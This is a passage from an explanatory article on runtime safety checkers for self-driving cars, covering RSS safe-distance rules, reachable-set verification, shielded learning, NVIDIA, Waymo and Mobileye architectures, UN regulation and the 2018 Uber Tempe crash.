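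*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) gives the German legal minimum as a gap of roughly two seconds, which is 40 metres at this speed. An RSS car can thus drive closer than the law permits or further back than most drivers would tolerate, depending on what its designers assume about brakes. The last row is for a front car that could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that planning for this would make normal traffic flow impossible.

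The response time has to include every delay between the front car braking and the rear car reacting. This matters for cars that hand some driving functions to remote computers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to such cars. Near the values in the first row, each extra tenth of a second adds almost 4 metres to the gap.

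### The required response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not start driving again.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions uses induction over time. A collision can only happen after a dangerous moment. At the first such moment, the gap equals the minimum, which is by definition enough for the required response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car is stationary, and the argument then repeats. In shield terms, the braking procedure is the fallback, and a formula describes the recoverable states, so no search is needed to find them.

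A car surrounded by others can apply the rule to each of them separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule makes only the rear car responsible for keeping a safe distance. If the front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. The platoon shields that make each car responsible for the gap in front of it avoid circular reasoning in much the same way.

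*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also checked the single-lane proof mechanically. It modelled RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, proved that RSS rules out collisions along the lane, and translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Steering and right of way are harder to formalise. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS does not state its rules of conduct in logic, so nobody can derive what they imply in combination, and proposes a logic of obligations and permissions for them. This objection matters little for the distance formula, but it is fair for a rule like "right of way is given, not taken".

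### A promise about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise that a car following RSS will never cause an accident, but not that it will never be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars on all sides, could not avoid a collision if one of them swerved into it. They remark that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They base their definition of "cause" on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

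Five rules express this duty. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must give way without insisting on right of way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. A second minimum distance applies to sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. When the gap becomes too small because another driver cut in, that driver is at fault under RSS, but the car behind still has to respond.

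If everyone obeyed the rules and the bounds held, there would be no accidents, but the bounds can fail without anyone driving recklessly. If the front car in the first example braked at 10 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² the rule allowed for, it would stop 5 metres earlier than expected. If the rear car then accelerated throughout its assumed response time and braked at only 4 m/s², it would hit the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h, despite having done everything RSS requires. Whether anyone is to blame depends on whether 8 m/s² was a reasonable assumption, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set such values.

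So far the most concrete result is an industry standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022. For a list of traffic scenarios, it sets out the minimum set of assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. It is not tied to RSS. According to IEEE's working group on behavioral safety, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that a complete system is safe. Developers must still choose and justify the numerical values for these assumptions, which determine whether the gap is 24 metres or 63. A companion document, IEEE 3321, advises them on how to do this. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), an amendment with further scenarios and types of road user came out in May 2026, and the working group's eight voting companies include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber.

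### Predicting every legal movement

A distance formula suits cars in lanes. At a junction with cyclists and pedestrians, a more general method is to compute each road user's reachable set, which contains every state it could reach by a given time. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) built a checker on this idea in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*. They aim for "legal safety", which means the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. RSS offers a similar guarantee. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) had already noted that earlier work with reachable sets also excludes behaviour for which the other driver alone would be responsible.

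The earlier framework by Pek, Koschi and Althoff sets out the cycle that the checker repeats while the car is moving:

1. Predict the others. For each road user, the checker starts with all positions and speeds compatible with the sensor reading and its error. It then computes every place that road user could occupy, given a maximum acceleration and some legal limits. Cars may not reverse along a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane for oncoming traffic.
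2. Plan a fallback. The checker keeps the first part of the planner's trajectory and attaches a manoeuvre that brakes or swerves clear of all those places.
3. Verify the combination. The checker computes the area the car itself might cover, including small deviations from the planned path, and tests whether it ever overlaps with the others' areas.
4. Act. If there is no overlap, the car follows the first part of the plan and stores the new fallback in memory. Otherwise it carries out the fallback from the last successful cycle.

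The stored fallback is still safe when the car needs it, because it allowed for every legal movement other road users could have made in the meantime. Provided the car starts with a verified fallback, it always has one. It can use the stored fallback even if the checking computer breaks down.

As in the Simplex architecture, the check must determine whether the backup would still succeed after the next piece of the plan. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples to a popular design that checks only whether the plan leads to a collision. The backup must also end in a suitable place. A stationary car is safe at the side of a road but not in the middle of a junction, so Pek's fallbacks stop the car before or beyond the junction.

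Reachable sets grow quickly. A car driving at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit in one of the framework's tests, may two seconds later have stopped after about 6 metres or travelled 36 metres. Assuming that it never exceeds 14 m/s lowers the upper figure to 27 metres. After a few more seconds, the sets of several cars can cover the whole road, leaving no room for any plan. The checker therefore verifies only the start of the planner's trajectory plus the fallback. The planner may look much further ahead and assume that others will do what seems most likely.

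Computing speed used to be the other obstacle. *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, TUM's account of the 2020 work, explains that the checker predicts three to six seconds ahead and replaces real road users with simplified models that can move more freely. This is conservative, since the simplified pedestrian can reach every place the real one can. In Pek's Munich test, the prediction took about 20 milliseconds per call and the fallback planning took 16.

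### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

Pek put the checker into a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 experiments on a fenced test track. Some planners ignored obstacles at random. The car stayed safe in every experiment, including those with evasive manoeuvres at a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s². The track could not reproduce dense city traffic, so Pek recorded real situations around Munich and replayed them in simulation.

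In one recording, the car was due to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. The checker rejected the turn for about three seconds because it could not rule out a collision with an oncoming car before a cyclist had passed. It accepted the turn once the cyclist was gone. Pek repeated the scenario with a planner that ignored other traffic. That car also stopped before the junction and then turned safely, though it braked at up to 6 m/s². In a scenario with a jaywalking pedestrian, the same planner needed almost constant correction, yet the car averaged a slightly higher speed than with a sensible planner (6.36 m/s compared with 6.09 m/s). These tests demonstrate well that the guarantee does not depend on the planner, but they cover few situations, and the recorded road users could not react to the simulated car.

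A safe checker is of little use if it intervenes too often, so Pek also measured how often it would do so. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route in afternoon commuter traffic, and the checker ran afterwards on the recordings. For each check, the plan was the driver's current steering and pedal inputs, held constant for six seconds. In the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded. Pek examined the 101 failures by hand.

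| Why the check failed | Number | Pek's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty in the sensor data | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | false alarm |
| Optimisation software found no solution | 14 | false alarm |
| Another car leaving the mapped road | 7 | false alarm |

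Only 1.6% of checks failed, but the checker ran almost five times a second, so the 101 failures in 21 minutes averaged one every 12 or 13 seconds. There would be fewer separate interventions, since one situation often caused several consecutive failures. All seven in the last row, for example, came from a single car turning into a parking area. Pek counts 54 of the failures as false alarms. Including the 18 cases of poor sensor data would raise the total to 72. Sudden braking without cause is itself a hazard, and a fallback manoeuvre can injure someone, as a Cruise robotaxi's did in San Francisco in 2023. The longest intervention in the Munich drive, a false alarm caused by the parking car, would have cut the speed from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in under two seconds.

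Pek also asked 31 people to try an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the checker. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenarios and more comfortable in three. However, only the version with the checker received information about cars cutting in, so this information may explain the better ratings, rather than the verified fallback.

### Lane changes chosen by a learner

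A checker of this kind can also supervise reinforcement learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used drone recordings of German motorways. They replaced one car in each recording with a simulated car that had to reach the spot where the original was about 12 seconds later. The learner could change lane to the left or right or stay in its lane. Before each choice, the safety layer computed trajectories for these actions, compared them with everything the surrounding cars could do and removed the unsafe actions. If none remained, a verified cruise control took over. This safety layer is a pre-shield that computes the safe actions during the drive.

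They trained two kinds of neural network, each with and without the safety layer. The recurrent network has a memory of earlier moments.

| Network | Safety layer | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | no | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Recurrent | no | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Feedforward | yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| Recurrent | yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |

The collision figures cover only accidents that the learner caused. Krasowski and colleagues excluded cases such as a recorded car hitting the simulated one from behind, because a recorded car cannot brake. This is consistent with legal safety, but we cannot infer from the zero collisions how often such a car would be hit in real traffic. The layer's drawback is that the car missed its goal in one of every eight runs with the better network and one in four with the other. Its average speed was almost the same as the human drivers', so the misses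 seem to come from lane changes it could not make rather than from slow driving.

When Krasowski and colleagues switched the layer off after training, the learners that had trained with it collided in 23% and 27% of runs, compared with about 1% for learners trained without it. This confirms that a pre-shield has to stay on after training.

Learners that had trained without the layer had no collisions once it was added, and they reached the goal in 87% of runs, as often as the best learner that had trained with it. In the cruise-control experiments, by contrast, adding a shield after training led to much larger gaps than training with one. The penalties probably explain part of the difference. The lane-change learners lost points whenever they came closer than the safe distance, with a penalty that grew steeply as the gap closed, so they had less reason to rely on actions that the layer would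 later forbid. The lane-change tasks were also much shorter. Training with the layer took 16 times as long as training without it, because each step took almost 50 times as long, although the learner needed only a third as many steps.

The bounds matter here as much as in RSS. Krasowski and colleagues assume a response time of 0.32 seconds and the same maximum braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars, which gives a safe distance of only 6.4 metres at 20 m/s. If the following car could brake at no more than 8 m/s², it would need 14 metres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, a later paper by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends the layer to city streets and junctions.

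A language model can also choose the manoeuvre. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes the traffic to the model in words and asks it for a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as slowing down while staying in the lane. It translates each manoeuvre into a logical formula, combines it with formalised traffic rules and computes the set of states the car could reach while satisfying all of them and avoiding every predicted obstacle. It then selects the highest-ranked manoeuvre for which this set never becomes empty. If the model answers too late, makes something up or proposes nothing that passes, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

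Because the exact reachable set is too hard to compute, Lin and colleagues test whether a slightly larger set that contains it is empty. If the larger set is empty, the manoeuvre is certainly impossible. If it isn't, a safe trajectory may still not exist, so a trajectory planner has to find one within the set, and the fail-safe trajectory remains necessary. Lin and colleagues also stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the program predicts other road users.

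### Drivers who break the rules

Legal safety assumes that other road users obey the law, but many don't. When a driver breaks an assumed rule, the framework's checker drops that assumption for that driver and predicts a wider range of movements from then on. This helps with a driver who is already on the wrong side of the road, but it can come too late for a pedestrian who steps off the pavement, because the checker rules out that movement until the pedestrian makes it.

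Pek's jaywalking test illustrates the difficulty. The pedestrian was walking along the pavement, looking at a phone. Before the pedestrian stepped into the road, Pek removed the rule against crossing, and the car then braked in time. Pek suggests that in practice a separate program could predict when to lift such a rule. That program would probably be learned, and the proof would not cover its mistakes.

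A checker can assume that other road users obey fewer traffic rules, but it will then raise more false alarms. The 33 false alarms occurred because the checker had no right-of-way rules and so allowed for oncoming drivers turning across the car's path. Adding those rules would remove these false alarms, but also the protection against drivers who ignore the rules. The same trade-off applies to RSS. Its fifth rule requires the car to avoid an accident that someone else is about to cause only if it can, so the rule does not guarantee that the accident will be avoided.

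Assumptions about people's physical limits are easier to check than assumptions that they will obey the rules. Krasowski and colleagues note that bounds on movement leave the car no room if they are too wide and fail to cover what people really do if they are too narrow. They recommend testing the models against recorded movements to find any that fall outside the predicted set. The test will still miss rare behaviour that nobody has recorded.

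### What the sensors miss

Both methods cover only the road users on the checker's list. The reachable-set framework allows for errors in their measured positions and speeds by starting with a set of possible states, but it does not account for a cyclist the sensors failed to detect.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception as a separate problem. They propose at least two independent sensing systems, so that a dangerous mistake would require both to fail at once. If each failed once in about 30,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They therefore think 100,000 hours of recorded driving could be enough to validate the sensors. This estimate depends on the failures being independent, but heavy rain can affect cameras and laser scanners at the same time.

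A road user hidden behind a lorry is easier to handle, because the car knows which areas it cannot see. In the Munich test, Pek placed imaginary vehicles at the edge of the sensors' view. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, go further and track where a hidden car could be. If the car has been watching the only entrance to a hidden stretch of road and nobody has driven in, the calculation continues to treat that stretch as empty. Their planner prepares one branch in case no one appears and another in case someone does, and both must be free of collisions. As motivation, they cite three Waymo collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV had blocked the view. The method worked in a simulated scenario, but it assumes that the car perfectly perceives everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users follow the rules.

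### The cost of caution

An overcautious car obstructs traffic and may surprise the drivers behind it. Part of the caution comes from the choice of fallback. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentle braking makes a fallback more comfortable but also longer. The checker then has to predict further ahead, and it rejects more plans. A car with a harsher fallback will therefore use it less often. The paper settled on braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise, which gives a stopping distance of 24.5 metres from 14 m/s, compared with about 12 metres at 8 m/s².

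Whether the caution of the RSS distances is a fault also depends on their purpose. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult traffic situations for testing self-driving cars, describes the distances as intentionally conservative. It presents this as desirable on the road but a hindrance in the search for tests, where the interesting cases are physically survivable but the tested car fails them. It therefore replaces the RSS distances with ones closer to the physical limit.

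*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tested a related filter in a simulation of a junction without traffic lights. In 100 random cases, a learned controller caused collisions in 4 with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter there were no collisions, but it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it. A hundred cases without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%, so the result is evidence of a large improvement but does not show that the rate is low enough for road use.

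*ConDR* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the boundary of the safe set for systems with too many variables to compute it on a grid. In its aircraft simulations, 14% to 22% of runs without a filter ended in a collision. ConDR had the lowest collision rate of the methods compared, without intervening more often. Its rate was zero in only some of the tests, as expected when a network estimates the safe set.

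An ordinary barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that is enough at that moment, which can lead to larger corrections later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of those future corrections but keeps the original safety conditions, so a poor estimate can make the filter intervene more than necessary but not make it unsafe. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, this method roughly halved the average amount of intervention.

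## Production cars with a learned driver and an independent checker

The checkers described so far were research systems whose developers published in detail how they worked. Companies now use a similar arrangement on public roads, with a learned system driving and a separate layer guarding against its mistakes, but they publish much less about it. NVIDIA, Waymo and Mobileye have each described such a design, mostly in blog posts and slides. The protection the extra layer provides depends largely on whether it fails at the same moments as the system it checks.

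### How shared causes weaken a second check

Suppose a learned driver and its checker each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their failures are unrelated, they will both miss the same hazard one time in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each one's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun shining into a camera they share. These misses occur once in 10,000 hazards, and the checker never catches them. The remaining misses are unrelated and coincide less than once in a million hazards. The joint rate is

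0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001008

or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the first calculation suggested.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss the same hazard |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| all | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of failures have a common cause, eliminating all of the checker's unrelated misses would reduce the joint failure rate by less than 1%. With the same share, the two sensing systems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed would fail together about once in 300,000 hours rather than once in a billion.

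Separate hardware removes some common causes of failure, such as a broken lens or a failed power supply. It doesn't help if both networks were trained on the same recordings and those recordings include no overturned lorries. The share of failures common to both paths is also hard to measure, because engineers have to observe many hazards to find even a few that both paths missed.

### NVIDIA: two driving systems side by side

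NVIDIA's DRIVE AV driving software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes it as an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel. An end-to-end system learns the whole task, from sensor data to driving decisions, while a classical stack is mainly rule-based software.

NVIDIA vice president Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This suggests that the stack can perceive the road and plan a path by itself, which would make it a second driver rather than a filter on the network's trajectory. But Kani doesn't specify which distances or traffic rules the stack checks, when it overrules the network, or what the car does next.

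It is also unclear how much hardware the two systems share. Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), an article on a small technology site, describes a San Francisco demonstration in which the car used only cameras and radar and ran both systems on a processor capable of 254 trillion operations per second. If both systems depend on the same cameras and chip, a fault in the cameras or the chip could disable both. Kani mentions varied sensors and redundant hardware in the car's underlying platform, but does not say how they are divided between the two systems.

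In the CLA, a human driver provides a further check. The software is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. People are slow and often inattentive supervisors, but a processor fault does not affect them.

Some of the evidence comes from outside NVIDIA. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, when it tested 49 models. Its ratings cover automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, but also how well the car protects people in a crash, so they only partly measure the software. The score does not depend on which of the two systems applied the brakes. Kani also reports that NVIDIA successfully completed an assessment of DRIVE AV by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Neither result shows how often the classical system intervenes,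 or how often it is right to do so.

### Waymo: validating a generated trajectory

Waymo operates robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, so its checks cannot rely on a driver to take over. The company described its architecture in December 2025, at a time when, according to Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, it was trying to rebuild trust after several deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out roughly the following sequence:

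1. One part of the model combines data from cameras, lidar (laser scanning) and radar. Another part interprets unusual scenes from camera images, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.
2. A decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do. It generates trajectories for the car, along with signals for validating them.
3. A separate validation layer in the car verifies the trajectories.

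The parts of Waymo's model exchange information mainly as long lists of numbers that only the network can interpret, but the model also produces a compact description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo says that this description allows safety validation while the car is driving. A conventional program can use it to test whether a trajectory passes through an object.

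However, the same model produces the trajectory and at least some of the signals used to validate it. If the model fails to detect a cyclist, it may plan a path through the cyclist, and a checker that relied on the model's list of objects would find the path clear. The validation layer should be better at catching a plan that mishandles something the model has detected. Waymo calls the layer "separate and rigorous" but doesn't explain whether it processes sensor data independently, whether it has its own computer, or what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory.

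Waymo has a second kind of check, which reviews driving after the event. A program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor decisions, engineers' tools generate better alternatives for training, and a simulator tests the result. The Critic is a monitor and cannot stop a car from making a mistake. The Critic, the driving system and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because improving the model benefits all three, but a blind spot in the model could also cause a driving error that the simulations omit and the Critic misses.

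Waymo has the strongest road record of the three companies. In December 2025 it reported well over 100 million miles without a human driver and a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. Serious injuries can be compared meaningfully over this distance because they are more common than fatal accidents. At the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed, human drivers would have only about three fatal accidents in 100 million miles.

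The comparison is Waymo's own and covers the whole service, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where to operate. Outsiders would need to know how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory, and what would have happened without the rejection, to work out what the layer contributes. Waymo also decides internally when new software is ready. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance.

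### Mobileye: primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye uses three systems with different jobs. The primary system proposes a trajectory, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies an alternative. The car follows the primary's trajectory if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if it doesn't. Mobileye chose this design because majority voting among three systems, which engineers often use to guard against a faulty component, fails for many driving decisions. As its paper *Driving AI* points out, there is no majority if one system proposes turning left, another turning right and a third going straight on.

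Mobileye states a theorem about this arrangement in its slides. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of order ε². It is easy to see why by listing the ways in which the car can end up with a bad plan:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its proposal.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects the proposal, and the fallback is wrong too.
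- The primary is right, the guardian rejects the proposal anyway, and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires at least two failures. If all three systems fail at the same rate ε, the probabilities of these cases add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, which is also the error rate of a majority vote among three systems on a yes-or-no question. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the car gets a bad plan about three times in a million. The theorem assumes that failures are independent, so it provides no evidence that Mobileye's three systems fail independently. If a tenth of their failures affected all three at once, the rate of bad plans would again be about one in 10,000.

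Mobileye's arrangement resembles a post-shield, except that a shield falls back on an action proved safe within a model, while Mobileye's falls back on another system that is usually right. If the guardian raises a false alarm, the car can therefore continue on an alternative plan instead of making an emergency stop. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports the company's argument that a simpler rule, under which any one of the car's three kinds of sensor can trigger braking, would triple the rate of unnecessary braking.

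The guardian checks different things for different tasks. The example in the slides is the position of the lane, while *Driving AI* uses a whole trajectory. Mobileye uses its RSS formula for the distance to other cars, and the slides list this formula among several calculations that need no learning.

Mobileye has long tried to separate the sensors as well. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company announced that it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. A camera fault would then leave the radar and lidar system working.

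The published evidence consists mostly of methods and targets. Mobileye tests its perception software on recordings from customers' cars, which have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance functions. These tests can reveal a missed pedestrian, but not how the complete car would have behaved afterwards, because its actions would have changed what the sensors saw next. AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises Mobileye's two main requirements. The system must go at least as long between failures as a human driver, and it must take no unreasonable risks, with the supplier disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. Neither requirement measures how often all the safeguards fail together.

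### Why a simple checker can carry the strictest requirement

Vehicle safety standards give companies another reason to separate the checker from the learned driver. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid harm. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. ASIL D requires the strictest development and testing, while hazards below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

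A large driving network is poorly suited to ASIL D because the standard calls for engineers to trace software back to written requirements and test it against them, which nobody can do for millions of trained weights. However, the standard allows engineers to divide a requirement between redundant parts. If "the car must not steer into an occupied lane" is an ASIL D requirement, they can develop a checker that blocks such manoeuvres to ASIL D and the learned driver under ordinary quality management. The two must be sufficiently independent, so the engineers have to look for single causes that could make both fail and for faults in one that could spread to the other.

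The ASIL D requirement then also applies to whatever the checker relies on. If the checker gets its list of obstacles from the learned network, the network becomes part of the ASIL D function again, and separating the driver from the checker achieves very little. Certifying the operating system they share is useful, but it doesn't show that the driving programs make safe decisions. Kani reports that NVIDIA's operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D standards, which is evidence only that the driving programs run on reliable software.

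A car can also be dangerous when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a camera system may work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for the sky. ISO 21448 calls protection against such cases "safety of the intended functionality" and requires developers to search for situations their design handles badly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including the selection of training data and monitoring after release.

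These standards matter for the checker as well as for the driver, because the checker's rules may be short, but recognising a pedestrian usually requires another learned network. A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by having the checker test only whether lidar or radar detects something solid in the planned path, without identifying it, though such a checker would probably brake for some harmless objects.

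### What the UN regulation requires

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules come in two nearly identical versions because countries belong to different agreements. Regulation No. 185 lets a vehicle approved in one participating country be sold in the others. Countries including the United States, China and Canada supported a parallel global technical regulation, which lacks this mutual recognition.

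Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global version, notes that it does not automatically change US law. China has its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

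The draft requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. According to Sidley, it sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no particular technology. It states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it doesn't require a separate checker to prevent one.

The rules require the car to respond to its own failures. A summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists three kinds: those that other vehicle systems warn about, those that a human driver would notice without a warning, and those in the driving system itself. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a system that relies on a person as backup asks that person to take over and, if nobody responds, brings the vehicle to a safe, controlled state. Features that don't need a backup person must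 handle the situation themselves.

This kind of monitoring, unlike a shield, checks whether the system can still do its job, for example after a sensor has failed. A fully working network can still choose a dangerous lane change, and the car may then have no fault to detect. A manufacturer could use a trajectory checker to help argue that such mistakes are rare enough, but it could also rely on testing.

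Manufacturers must continue to monitor their vehicles after the sale, report safety-relevant events and record data for investigators. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows that the draft guidance on reportable failures also covers loss of redundancy, which would matter if a car's checker stopped working. Regulators are still looking for good warning signs in ordinary driving data. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test that the European Commission presented in October 2026, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judged by following distance, a crash would therefore look riskier than a normal drive about 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting trends in a fleet, but an alarm that triggered braking would need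 to be far more accurate.

Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, warned that without independent assessment a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" by the manufacturer. The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The organisation also wants companies to report the miles driven with the system on, because crash counts are hard to interpret without them. It recommends that they also report when the system fails or tries to reach a safe stop. These reports would give outsiders some of the evidence about runtime safeguards that companies do not currently share.

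The regulation does not apply to driver-assistance systems, so it does not cover the Mercedes CLA. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* points to a separate UN regulation, No. 171, for these systems.

### The case for a single network

Some developers, most prominently Tesla and the British company Wayve, prefer to have one end-to-end network do nearly all the driving, with few hand-written rules around it. They argue mainly that a description of the scene written for a conventional program omits useful details. For example, a list of objects may record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. A network trained on the whole task can learn to use such details, and it can improve with more data without anyone rewriting its rules.

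There are also economic reasons. Japan told the UN working group in an October 2026 paper (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, because they depend less on detailed maps. A second driving system needs more computing power and engineering.

A checker can also make a good driver worse. If it examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, the car will react to a false alarm about once every three hours. As the learned driver improves, real mistakes become rarer while the false alarms continue, so a growing proportion of the interventions are unnecessary. This is a good reason to make the checker more accurate, but it justifies removing the checker only if measurements show that the false alarms do more harm than the driver's remaining mistakes would do without it.

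The Japanese paper also lists the drawbacks of a single network: outsiders can see little of how it reaches a decision, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure, and investigators may not find the cause of an accident. A separate check is still possible. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network beside a classical system, and Waymo trains its model end to end while keeping a description of the scene that other software can read. Japan proposed that the working group first identify the issues specific to end-to-end systems, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

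## Road incidents in which the safeguard was off, late or harmful

Companies rarely publish their logs, but investigators and regulators can demand them after a serious incident. The records of three incidents in the United States are detailed enough to trace what the safeguard did step by step. A fourth incident, in China, is less well documented but adds to what the third shows. Investigators found no broken sensor or computer in the first two incidents, and in the third the cars' cautious behavior worked as designed.

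### Tempe, 2018: a one-second pause before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own automated driving system, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

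| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | unknown object | stationary, outside the path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | vehicle or unknown, alternating | stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | unknown object | partly in the lane; car plans to steer around it |
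| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's path; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | bicycle | pause ends; warning sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39 | bicycle | operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors first detected Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, which left enough room for a gentle stop. But the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier positions each time. When it had enough data to predict a path, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software therefore predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

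Uber's rule for emergencies then took effect. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. It then held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The operator got no warning when the pause began.

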